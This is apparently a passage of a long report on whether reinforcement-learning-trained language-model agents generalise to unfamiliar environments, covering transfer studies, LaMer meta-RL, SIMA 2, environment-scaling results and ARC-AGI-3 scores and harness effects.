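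Moving the objects between attempts while keeping the rules the same would show whether a player had learned the rules or memorised a route. A player who had learned that a certain pair of objects makes a black cube would look for that pair in its new position, while one who knew only the route would have to start again.

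## Does training language-model agents in some environments help them in others?

Developers also train language-model agents in many environments, such as simulated websites, code repositories and office software. They hope an agent will apply what it learns there to tasks it hasn't practised. The heads of AI companies disagree about how well this works.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and the founder of Safe Superintelligence, took the sceptical view in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, saying that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people". One of his examples was a programming assistant that fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. Yet the same models do well on difficult tests. Sutskever had heard that every company has teams building new reinforcement learning environments, and he suggested that the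 mismatch arises because these teams take ideas, perhaps without meaning to, from the benchmarks on which the company wants to look good. If training in these environments does little for other tasks, test scores will rise faster than usefulness.

Sutskever compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career.

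Sutskever also addressed the objection that evolution gives people a head start. He said evolution may explain how easily people learn to see and move, but mathematics and programming are too recent for it to explain how people learn them. If people learn these reliably too, they probably have a better way of learning. This argument addresses inherited knowledge, but not what people learn from other activities before they write their first program.

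Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defended the use of many environments in Patel's early 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*. Patel had raised an objection loosely based on the views of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. It held that a system that could learn like a person wouldn't need a purpose-built environment for every piece of office software. Amodei answered that the aim isn't to teach each skill separately. He recalled that OpenAI's first GPT model, trained on a narrow range of fiction, generalised poorly to other kinds of text, while GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the web, did much better. He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course as developers move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

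Amodei accepted that models need far more data than people and called this a puzzle, though probably not an important one. He gave no measurements of transfer. He cited published results in which scores on mathematics contests rise steadily with the amount of training, but those models had trained on mathematics contests.

### Harder tasks, other environments, several environments

To find out how far the benefits of training extend, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, with about 3 billion and 7 billion weights. They used five text environments:

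- WebShop, where the agent finds and buys a product in a simulated online shop;
- SearchQA, where it answers questions with the help of a search engine;
- TextCraft, where it makes items from the game Minecraft;
- ALFWorld, where it does household tasks;
- BabyAI, where it follows instructions in a grid world.

The researchers first tested generalisation within each environment. They split its tasks into easy and hard ones by how often the 7B model solved them before reinforcement learning. After training on only the easy WebShop tasks, that model's score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5 out of 100. The same approach raised its hard-task score from 21.4 to 89.7 in ALFWorld, but only from 10.4 to 21.1 in SearchQA. Training on easy tasks and then hard ones usually worked best. Some of these gains probably came from learning how the environment works, which helps with every task in it.

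In the second test, the agent trained in one environment and was then tested in the other four without further training. The table shows the 7B model's scores.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
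| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

The agent gained an average of 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others. The 3B model gained an average of 51 and 3.3 points, respectively. Most of the changes in the other environments were gains, but some were large losses.

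The best transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop, where the 7B model gained 18 points. Both environments involve searching. Before training, the model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search box. After practising on SearchQA, it searched for the key details and picked them out of the results.

In the third test, Xi and colleagues trained agents in several environments, one after another. An agent that learned WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly more than one trained on TextCraft alone, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. Training in all five environments in sequence worked about as well as mixing them together. One small model can therefore learn several sets of skills, but the test doesn't show that these skills transfer to a new environment, because the agents had practised in all five.

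When agents trained in two environments and were tested in the other three, their scores depended on which two they trained in and in what order. Training in BabyAI after TextCraft lowered the WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0. An agent trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored about 16 points higher on TextCraft than one trained in the reverse order.

### Why a new interface limits transfer

In a text environment, an agent has to decide what to do and write that decision as a command the environment accepts. Suppose a task takes ten steps, no mistake can be undone, and the agent makes the right decision 95% of the time. If its commands are always valid, it succeeds in 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of attempts. In an environment with unfamiliar commands, it might decide just as well but write a valid command only 80% of the time. It then succeeds in (0.95 × 0.8)¹⁰, or about 6%, of attempts. An agent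 that usually makes good decisions can therefore fail at almost every attempt because some of its commands are invalid.

Most environments allow some mistakes, and clear error messages can help an agent recover from them. But ALFWorld answers every invalid command with "Nothing happens", so the agent can't tell whether it used the wrong word or tried something impossible. Xi and colleagues think this is one reason why training in another environment helped so little on ALFWorld, where the 7B model never gained more than 5 points from it.

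BabyAI, by contrast, lists the valid actions at every step. After training on BabyAI, the agent's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the agent learning to depend on the list, which WebShop doesn't provide. The 3B model's results complicate this explanation, because the same training raised its WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4 while its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5. The five environments also differ in subject matter, length and feedback, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the interface.

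Some failures had little to do with the form of commands and involved losing track of the situation or of what had already happened. The researchers used another language model to sort the errors by type. On WebShop, these failures made up 4.3% of the errors by agents trained there and 21.9% of the errors by agents trained elsewhere.

### Which environments do the least damage elsewhere?

Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta (2026) got a worse result in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in one of four environments at a time and tested it in the other three. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory. The model almost never succeeded in SciWorld at first, so the researchers began by training it to imitate successful examples from SciWorld and its own earlier attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. Reinforcement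 learning then raised its success rate in the training environment by 20 to 61 percentage points, but its success rate fell in all 12 tests in other environments.

Xi and colleagues saw small gains on average while Liu and colleagues saw losses, perhaps partly because the models had different prior training. Liu and colleagues' Llama model had already trained in most of the test environments, so it had recently acquired skills to lose. The two studies also used different models, which may have contributed. Both used models far smaller than those AI companies sell, so neither settles the dispute between Sutskever and Amodei about leading models.

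Liu and colleagues then looked for features of the training environment that correlated with smaller losses, and proposed two. One is the richness of the observed state, which they measured as the average number of characters in an observation. The other is planning complexity, which they measured as the average number of steps per attempt, counting every failure as 50 steps. The last column below is the average share of its starting success rate that the model kept in the other three environments.

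| Training environment | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt | Success rate kept elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 90% |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 84% |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 73% |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 68% |

The two best environments score fairly high on both features. WebShop has short tasks, and ALFWorld has short observations. Realism didn't predict the outcome. The model succeeded on 13.0% of SciWorld tasks after training on Sokoban's abstract grid, compared with 10.0% after training on ALFWorld's household tasks, which resemble SciWorld's much more closely.

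Four environments are very few for testing two explanations, and the researchers call their evidence "indicative rather than conclusive". The second measure is also ambiguous because it counts every failure as 50 steps. An environment where the model usually fails will therefore appear to need long plans, even if its tasks are hard for some other reason.

Another possible explanation is that the model learned less in SciWorld and Sokoban, and so changed less. To check this, Liu and colleagues trained the model for longer in both, until the improvement on Sokoban exceeded that on ALFWorld. Training in SciWorld and Sokoban still led to the best and second-best performance, respectively, in other environments.

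They also tested the first feature directly by adding irrelevant text to observations. In ALFWorld, for example, the agent might read that the wall is painted blue, or that a monitor shows a page from an online shop. They added such text in about half of the training attempts and left the tasks, actions and rewards unchanged. Across both starting versions of the model, success in other environments rose in 11 of 15 comparisons, fell in three and stayed the same in one. After training on WebShop, for instance, the success rate on ALFWorld was 25.8% with the extra text and 17.0% without it.

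Adding useless text works much like randomising the background of a video game. But the result doesn't fully confirm the explanation based on richness. Sokoban's observations are long because they list the positions of walls and boxes, which the agent needs, while the added text was useless by design. The added text also mostly made drops in success rate smaller. In eight of the nine comparisons for the model that had trained on examples first, the success rate was still lower than before reinforcement learning.

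The imitation stage had mixed effects. Training on Sokoban cut the WebShop success rate by 56% in an earlier version of the model, which had not gone through that stage, but by only 11% in the later version. However, the imitation examples had not included Sokoban, and training on WebShop cut the later version's Sokoban success rate by 36%, while the earlier version's stayed about the same.

When developers don't know where an agent will be used, Liu and colleagues recommend training it in environments that have rich observations, require long plans and include a little irrelevant text, and using a broad mixture of examples in any imitation stage. They also recommend letting the model reason in writing before it acts, which helped preserve its performance in other environments even when it made no difference in the training environment.

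### Rewarding an agent for finding out

These experiments measure zero-shot transfer. An agent that does badly at first in a new environment could still be useful if it learned quickly from its mistakes, but ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't reward this kind of learning. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes LaMer, which applies meta-RL to language models to encourage it. Like RL², LaMer scores the agent on a whole session.

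A session in LaMer has up to three attempts and ends early if the agent succeeds. The training algorithm gives each action in an early attempt credit for what happens later in the session:

credit for step t of attempt n = g(n, t) + λ g(n+1) + λ² g(n+2) + …

Here g(n, t) is the discounted return from step t to the end of attempt n, g(n+1) is the whole return from the next attempt, and so on up to the last attempt. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later attempts count. With the usual value of 0.6, if the first attempt earns 0 and the second earns 1, the actions in the first attempt get a credit of 0.6. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give them 0, even if they had revealed the solution.

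The value of λ determines whether exploring is worthwhile. Suppose an agent has two attempts. It can guess each time, with a 0.5 chance of success, or spend the first attempt investigating and then succeed for certain. Guessing is worth 0.5 + λ × 0.5 × 0.5, because the agent needs the second attempt only half the time, and investigating is worth λ. Guessing is slightly better at λ = 0.6 (0.65 to 0.6), but investigating is better at λ = 0.9 (0.9 to 0.725). Jiang and colleagues found that the best value was about 0.6 in Sokoban and Webshop but higher in MineSweeper, where the player has to work out which hidden squares contain mines.

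As in RL², the model's weights stay fixed during a session. After each failed attempt, LaMer prompts the model to write a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. This text then becomes part of the model's input. Training also improves the reflections, using the reward from the attempt that follows.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights. For each task, LaMer used eight sessions of three attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning used 24 separate attempts, so both learned from the same amount of data. LaMer took about twice as long to train because the attempts in a session have to run one after another. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by LaMer and by the best of four ordinary algorithms.

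| Environment | Ordinary, first attempt | Ordinary, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

Within three attempts, LaMer was ahead by about 12 points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract swaps the MineSweeper and Webshop figures.) On the first attempt, it was behind on MineSweeper and Webshop, so LaMer improved few-shot adaptation but lost some immediate performance.

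The ordinary agent gained almost nothing from trying again. It solved 52% of MineSweeper boards on the first attempt and 55% within three. If each attempt at any board had had an independent 52% chance of success, it would have solved 89% within three. It must have kept failing on largely the same boards, much as Ghosh's maze agents kept walking into the same wall. Jiang and colleagues found that ordinary training had made the model's behaviour less varied, while LaMer preserved more of the original variety.

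The written reflections helped most in Sokoban. LaMer solved 56.4% of puzzles there with only the reflections, slightly more than when it also had a record of its earlier moves. With the record alone, it solved 34.8%, fewer than the ordinary agent. Reflections alone also worked best in the other two environments, perhaps because they are shorter and more focused than a full record.

LaMer also did better on harder versions of the games. Both kinds of agent solved fewer tasks as the researchers added boxes to Sokoban and mines to MineSweeper, but at the hardest settings LaMer was still ahead by 10 points in Sokoban and 5 points in MineSweeper.

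Jiang and colleagues trained agents on four kinds of household task in ALFWorld and tested them on two others. LaMer solved 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object and 50.2% of those that involved moving two objects, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for the ordinary agent. LaMer led by 23 points on cooling, but it also led by 22 points on cleaning, which both agents had practised, so much of its advantage may reflect better learning in general. Cooling an object also uses the same rooms and much the same commands as heating one. These tests show adaptation to new goals within a familiar environment, but not that an agent trained this way would explore well in a different one.

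### SIMA 2 in games it had not practised

The environments in these studies each have their own commands. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 avoids this problem by watching the screen and using a keyboard and mouse in every game. It trained in seven commercial games and three research environments. Its developers then tested it in the Viking survival game ASKA and on 50 kinds of task in Minecraft. Neither game had been part of its training on games.

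*SIMA 2* reports success rates more than 10 percentage points higher than its predecessor, SIMA 1, in both ASKA and Minecraft. SIMA 2 completed 26 kinds of Minecraft task, while SIMA 1 completed two. For comparison, the developers recruited people who had played other video games but neither of these. On their first attempts, these people completed about 32% of selected ASKA tasks and 19% of selected Minecraft tasks. The developers suggest that SIMA 2's initial performance is approaching that of such newcomers, but caution against a direct comparison. People often ran out of time, while the agent failed because it explored poorly. People also learned so fast that they no longer counted as newcomers after two or three tasks.

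This is evidence of transfer to new games, but not all of it is due to reinforcement learning. SIMA 2 started as a Gemini model, learned mainly by imitating recordings of human play, and then went through reinforcement learning in its training environments. Gemini's knowledge probably helped a great deal in Minecraft, which people have written about extensively. ASKA is a better test because it only became available in June 2024. But general knowledge wasn't enough by itself. Without training on gameplay, two Gemini models completed only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks in SIMA 2's training environments.

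The developers also tested SIMA 2 in The Gunk, a story-driven game with an unfamiliar suction tool. The agent got through the first 15 to 20 minutes with a person giving it instructions as it played. It worked out how to operate the tool from the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen, which an agent that starts from random weights would be unable to interpret.

Learning to play games through imitation and reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some other tasks. It scored 8% lower than the original Gemini model on a programming test, 15% lower on a mathematics contest and 20% lower on difficult science questions.

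### Does adding environments improve transfer?

If Amodei is right, an agent should do better in unfamiliar environments as the number of training environments grows. To test this, researchers have to decide what counts as a new environment. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) distinguish between collecting more attempts at the same tasks, adding tasks under the same rules, and adding environments with different rules or interfaces. For example, a hundred new errands in the same online shop are new tasks, while a shop that requires different commands is a new environment. They argue that only the last kind prepares agents for changes in the rules, but they don't test this claim in the paper.

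*EnvFactory* (2026) reports training three sizes of Qwen3 model in 50, 75 and 85 software environments. Scores on unfamiliar tasks that require software tools rose as environments were added. They rose more from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85, which the paper interprets as diminishing returns. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so we would expect a smaller second gain even if every new environment helped equally.

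It is also easy to confuse the effect of the number of environments with the effects of other differences. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training on 20,000 artificial ones spread over four kinds of exercise. The artificial set led to better results on mathematics tests, a subject neither set covered. This is transfer to another subject, but the sets differed in content as well as variety, so either could have caused the improvement. A fairer comparison would keep the amount of training constant. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) describes a design in which every training run uses 7,680 samples and is tested on 30 environments that were not used in any run.

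In June 2026, the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) still listed the relationship between the number of environments and generalisation as an open question. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from October, offers an estimate. It measures failure as

L = −log(success rate),

and gives an exponent of 0.44, with an uncertainty of 0.04, for the number of different "worlds" in training. A world might be a code repository, an app or a website. If L falls in proportion to W^(−0.44), where W is the number of worlds, doubling W multiplies L by 0.74. An agent that succeeds half the time would then reach about 60% after one doubling and 69% after two.

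The tests used code repositories and apps that had not appeared in training, so the estimate is about transfer. But the web tests used only new tasks, not new sites. A new repository also changes the content more than the rules, because an agent may still edit files and run programs in the same way. The exponent may be smaller for environments that work differently.

*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) gives some idea of how quickly the benefits shrink as environments become less like those used in training. The researchers trained an agent in generated environments whose rules it had to discover. Its score rose by an average of 0.56 on new examples of the families it had trained on, and by 0.63 on unfamiliar families of similar optimisation problems. On more distant families, which changed the kind of decision required or restricted how the agent could investigate, the two average gains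 were only 0.24 and 0.16.

The same agent also improved on three benchmarks whose tasks and interfaces were not part of its training. It gained 2.84 points on tests of software tool use, and its travel-planning score rose from 0.700 to 0.794. In a simulated shop, its average result was 3.4 times that of the original model, though each was run only five times. These gains support Amodei's view that training can help beyond the skills it covers. But the agent improved much less when a problem required a different kind of decision, which fits part of Sutskever's criticism.

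Developers can also vary the harness, the interface through which the model receives observations and issues commands. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that researchers have often added tasks and environments while keeping the same harness. Its method trains the agent with several harnesses, so that no single way of receiving observations or issuing commands works throughout training.

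## How do the newest AI models compare with people in unfamiliar games?

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games without instructions, which allows a fairly direct comparison of how people and language models learn something new. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that the best models scored below 1% in March 2026, although people could solve every game. By September, one model had scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than a typical person on almost every level. The same model scored 62.7% when the software around it kept less of its earlier reasoning.

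### Games without instructions

Each game shows a screen of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't matter. Players have to find out for themselves what the controls do and how to win. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

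The designers tried to leave out anything a player could know from elsewhere, so the games contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, or conventions such as green for "go". Players can still use very basic knowledge: objects persist and collide, shapes can be symmetrical, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. The games therefore resemble the version of Dubey and colleagues' platform game in which plain blocks replaced the pictures.

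Each game also had to differ from the others. The developers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also ran random play for a million steps to check that luck alone would not win any level after the first.

The foundation published 25 of the games and kept 110 private. It uses 55 of the private games to test companies' models and the other 55 for a public competition. The private games are harder and deliberately use different mechanics from the published ones.

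### How the scoring works

An agent's score on a level depends on how many actions it needs compared with people:

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)².

If the human figure is 10 actions and the agent takes 100, the score is (10/100)², or 1%. An agent that takes 20 actions scores 25%. Squaring the ratio penalises agents that find the solution by trying almost everything. An agent that needs fewer actions than people can score above 100% on a level, up to 115%.

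Later levels count more towards a game's score. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 and the last 5/15. An agent that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. One that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%. A low score can mean that an agent failed to solve the games or that it solved them using many more actions than people.

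To limit costs, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. In an official test, it would stop the agent in the first example after about 50 actions, and the agent would score 0. The best score at launch was 0.5%, roughly what an agent would get by finishing only the first level of four of the 55 games at human speed.

The score counts only actions that affect the game. An agent can reason for any length of time before each move, so the score measures how much experience it needs, not how much computation it uses.

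### Which people set the standard?

The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, usually for no more than 20 minutes, and each person had one attempt. A game qualified only if at least two of the ten finished every level. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all.

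For each level, the human figure is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Leaving out people who got stuck makes the standard more demanding than an average over everyone. If the human figure is 10 actions, a person who takes 14 scores 51%, and a person who never finishes scores 0. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

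The selection of games favours people in another way, because the foundation sent back games that too few people could solve but had no similar rule for models. People also played several games in a 90-minute session, so they had some practice with the format by the later games.

### From under 1% to 100%

Models improved slowly until the summer. The best official score was still 1.5% at the end of June, according to Karten's *Continual Harness*. ARC Prize's results table shows that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the same model, each with a different harness. The foundation's results of 4 December, which Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*, again list the two scores separately.

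| Model | Month of result | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's table doesn't show which harness produced Claude Fable 5.2's score of 97.7%. It was probably the second, because the table's figures for the GPT-6 models and Gemini 4 Argon match their scores with that harness.

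With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. According to the trade magazine R&D World, this figure comes from a run at the highest reasoning setting, and the model averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level. The model therefore needed about half as much experience in these games as the people who set the standard. Even with the standard harness, it clearly outperformed the average tester, unless people would do much better on the private games than on the easier public ones.

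People still learned for far less money. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800, or $340 per game. The foundation paid each person $115 to $140 for a session of several games, plus $5 for each game solved.

### Why memory matters so much

After every action, the standard harness discards a model's private reasoning but keeps the notes the model chose to write in its replies. OpenAI examined the effect of this in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. The model had to work out the game again after each action from a record of its moves and some short notes, and the harness deleted the oldest part of that record when it grew beyond 175,000 characters.

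The 175,000-character limit leaves room for at most 42 screens of 4,096 cells each. The sixth level of one public game takes about 50 actions, so a model could lose the start of the level before finishing it, along with everything it had learned in earlier levels.

OpenAI changed two settings in the harness that runs GPT-5.6 Sol. The model kept its reasoning from one action to the next, and the harness summarised the history when it grew too long instead of deleting the oldest part. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. Its weights were the same in both tests, so the low score came partly from the harness. The higher score was still below the estimated human average of 48%.

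The effect is like removing the memory from an agent trained by RL². Even an agent that reasons well then has to start again on every move.

GPT-6 Astra's results at different reasoning settings fit this explanation. With the standard harness, it scored 62.7% at the highest setting and 38.6% at the medium one. With its reasoning preserved, it scored 98.6% and 98.4%. More reasoning before each move seems to have partly made up for what the model had forgotten, but to have made little difference when its reasoning was preserved. The standard run also cost less at the highest setting (about $26,000) than at the medium one (about $48,000), because the model finished games in fewer moves.

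Which harness is fairer depends on the comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's published scores by saying it uses the same setup for every model so that companies' special settings don't distort the ranking. This is reasonable for ranking models, though a uniform setup may still suit some of them better than others. For a comparison with people, the harness that preserves reasoning is more appropriate, because human players could remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

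### Writing the rules as a program

Memory helps only if an agent stores something useful in it. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe Schema, a harness that has a language model write down each game's rules as a working program. It involves the following steps:

1. Decide which parts of the screen are objects and which of their properties matter.
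2. Write a program that predicts how those properties change after each action.
3. Compare its predictions with the moves recorded so far, and correct the program where they disagree.
4. Use the program to plan a series of moves, make them in the real game, and revise the program if something unexpected happens.

Suppose a blue square moves one cell when the model presses a certain key. The model writes that rule into the program. Later the square stops in front of a grey cell, which the program did not predict, so the model adds the rule that grey cells block movement. The model can then try thousands of routes inside the program without making a move in the game. ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves made in the game, so this planning improves the score.

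Schema's models choose what to represent, whereas EMPA's programmers gave it a language made for such games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.33% in the official test. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored 98.98%. These scores are somewhat higher than a single run would have produced, because Zeng and colleagues reran any game with a score below 80, using a stronger model or a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. People had only one attempt.

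It is hard to tell which part of such a system matters most. One earlier agent wrote its rules as a program, regularly simplified them and checked them against every recorded observation. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) notes that one cannot tell from the agent's score which of the three was responsible. Other harnesses have also produced large gains, and NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system AVO raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

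High scores on the public games are weak evidence of how a model would do on unfamiliar ones, because developers can study the public games while they build a harness. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. It also hired researchers to build general harnesses using only three public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. Neither game was among the three that the researchers had worked with, so the result looks more mixed than the conclusion in the foundation's paper that gains from such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games.

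Newer models build rule systems of this kind without a harness that tells them to. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote game mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning and tracking the state of play. Claude Opus 5 had already translated some games into algebra, including equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Earlier models did this less well. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that they sometimes mistook a new game for a familiar one. People make that mistake too, but the player who was reminded of Mario soon dropped the idea.

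### Could training on similar games explain the rise?

The private games protect ARC-AGI-3 against simple memorisation, since a model can't have seen their solutions, but less so against practice on many similar games. A company could have a model invent games in the same format, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful attempts. With millions of such games, a "new" one might differ little from something in training, and the model would have less to work out for itself.

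The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Those puzzles store each colour as a number. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours, yet the model correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta in its reasoning. Its training data evidently included plenty of ARC data, whether or not Google intended this.

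François Chollet, who designed the benchmarks, expected the same of ARC-AGI-3. A later forum comment quotes a February 2026 post in which he predicted that scores would "go up fast" if the big companies targeted the games directly, and that models would master them in about a year. Models did so about six months after the launch.

The speed of the rise fits this prediction, but it also fits a general improvement in reasoning. OpenAI's test shows that GPT-5.6 Sol could already play much better in July than its official score suggested, so new training need not explain all of the later rise. Memory can't explain all of it either, because the best score with the standard harness rose from 7.78% in early July to 62.7% in early September, and those scores came from different models. OpenAI credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, but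 that description is too general to show whether the model practised on similar games.

ARC Prize links the rise to broader progress. According to Faisal, the foundation cites AI proofs of famous mathematical results in its December review and argues that they draw on the same abilities as the games, such as planning, memory and exploration. Practice on puzzle games is very unlikely to have produced those proofs, so they make a general improvement more likely. Practice on similar games may also have contributed to the rise.

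### What small systems can do

Small systems built for ARC-AGI-3 give some idea of how well a system can do when it is designed for the benchmark. In a preview competition in the summer of 2025, the foundation released three games and scored entries on three hidden ones. The winner, StochasticGoose from the company Tufa Labs, scored 12.58% and completed 18 levels. It used a small image-processing network, trained by reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen, and no language model.

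This is useful because most actions in these games do nothing. Of the 4,096 cells an agent can click on a screen, perhaps a dozen have any effect. An agent that can predict which ones do will explore much faster than one that clicks at random, even with no information about the goal. But as the foundation points out, it still has to find the winning combination by chance. The preview used only three hidden games, so the 12.58% score can't be compared directly with the scores of later models.

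Tufa Labs also won the 2026 competition, with 72.56%. Faisal explains that winning systems must be open source and able to run offline, so they can't use a company's large models. Earlier in the competition, ARC Prize gave a prize to The Duck, a Tufa Labs system that writes and runs Python code. The winning score is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% with the standard harness, but the competition uses a different set of private games and lets developers design the whole system around them.

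A developer who knows the format of ARC-AGI-3 can therefore score highly with a system that is much smaller than GPT-6.2 Astra and lacks its broad abilities. This makes the scores of general models harder to interpret, because nobody outside the companies that built them knows how much the models were prepared for the format.

Some general models do well on static puzzles but badly in unfamiliar games. In ARC Prize's table, Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines scored 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored only slightly higher on the puzzles, at 83.9%, but reached 72.44% on the games. Differences in harness may account for part of the gap between their game scores. The games also require a player to find and remember the relevant information, while a static puzzle presents all of it at once.

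### Replaying one game and explaining another

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that an agent can learn during its first run through a game. In July 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI used EBR-bench to test whether models improve over repeated games. Models played the same complex board game up to 30 times and did not get better. One possible cause is the lack of credit for exploration that LaMer was designed to fix, but the result doesn't show whether this was the reason.

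EBR-bench offers only a limited comparison with people because its human baseline comes from a single expert. One expert can show what good play looks like, but not how much an ordinary player would improve over 30 games. Epoch AI later changed the benchmark's strategy guide, so scores from before and after may not be comparable. The July results also came before GPT-6 Astra, which scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 than any model available at the time.

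*Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2025) introduced AutumnBench, which, unlike the other two tests, directly measures what a player has understood. Players first explore a small grid world with no goal and no score. They then predict hidden parts of the screen, plan how to reach a given outcome, or notice when one of the rules has changed. Memorising a winning sequence wouldn't help, because there is nothing to win in the first phase. The 517 people in the study did better than the three leading models of the time. Those models are now more than a year old and also did very poorly on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, so the result is a useful starting point but only weak evidence about the newest models.

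Success in commercial games is harder to interpret, because models may have read about them. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 at a time when it had already completed Pokémon FireRed, a game with many written guides. The model also beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after its training data ended. It could not have learned from guides to the sequel, but it may have learned from writing about the first game. The harnesses also differed, so prior knowledge is only one possible reason why the model did better in these games than on ARC-AGI-3.

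### What did reinforcement learning contribute?

A model's weights stay fixed while it plays ARC-AGI-3, so it can learn about a game only through in-context learning. It gained this ability from earlier training, which included reinforcement learning and pretraining on vast amounts of text.

Pretraining probably helps even though the games avoid words and familiar pictures. Models learn from code how programmers represent objects on a grid, and from writing about games that early levels often introduce mechanics that later levels build on. People who play video games expect this too. When a model writes a game's rules as a program or an equation, it uses skills learned from examples written by people.

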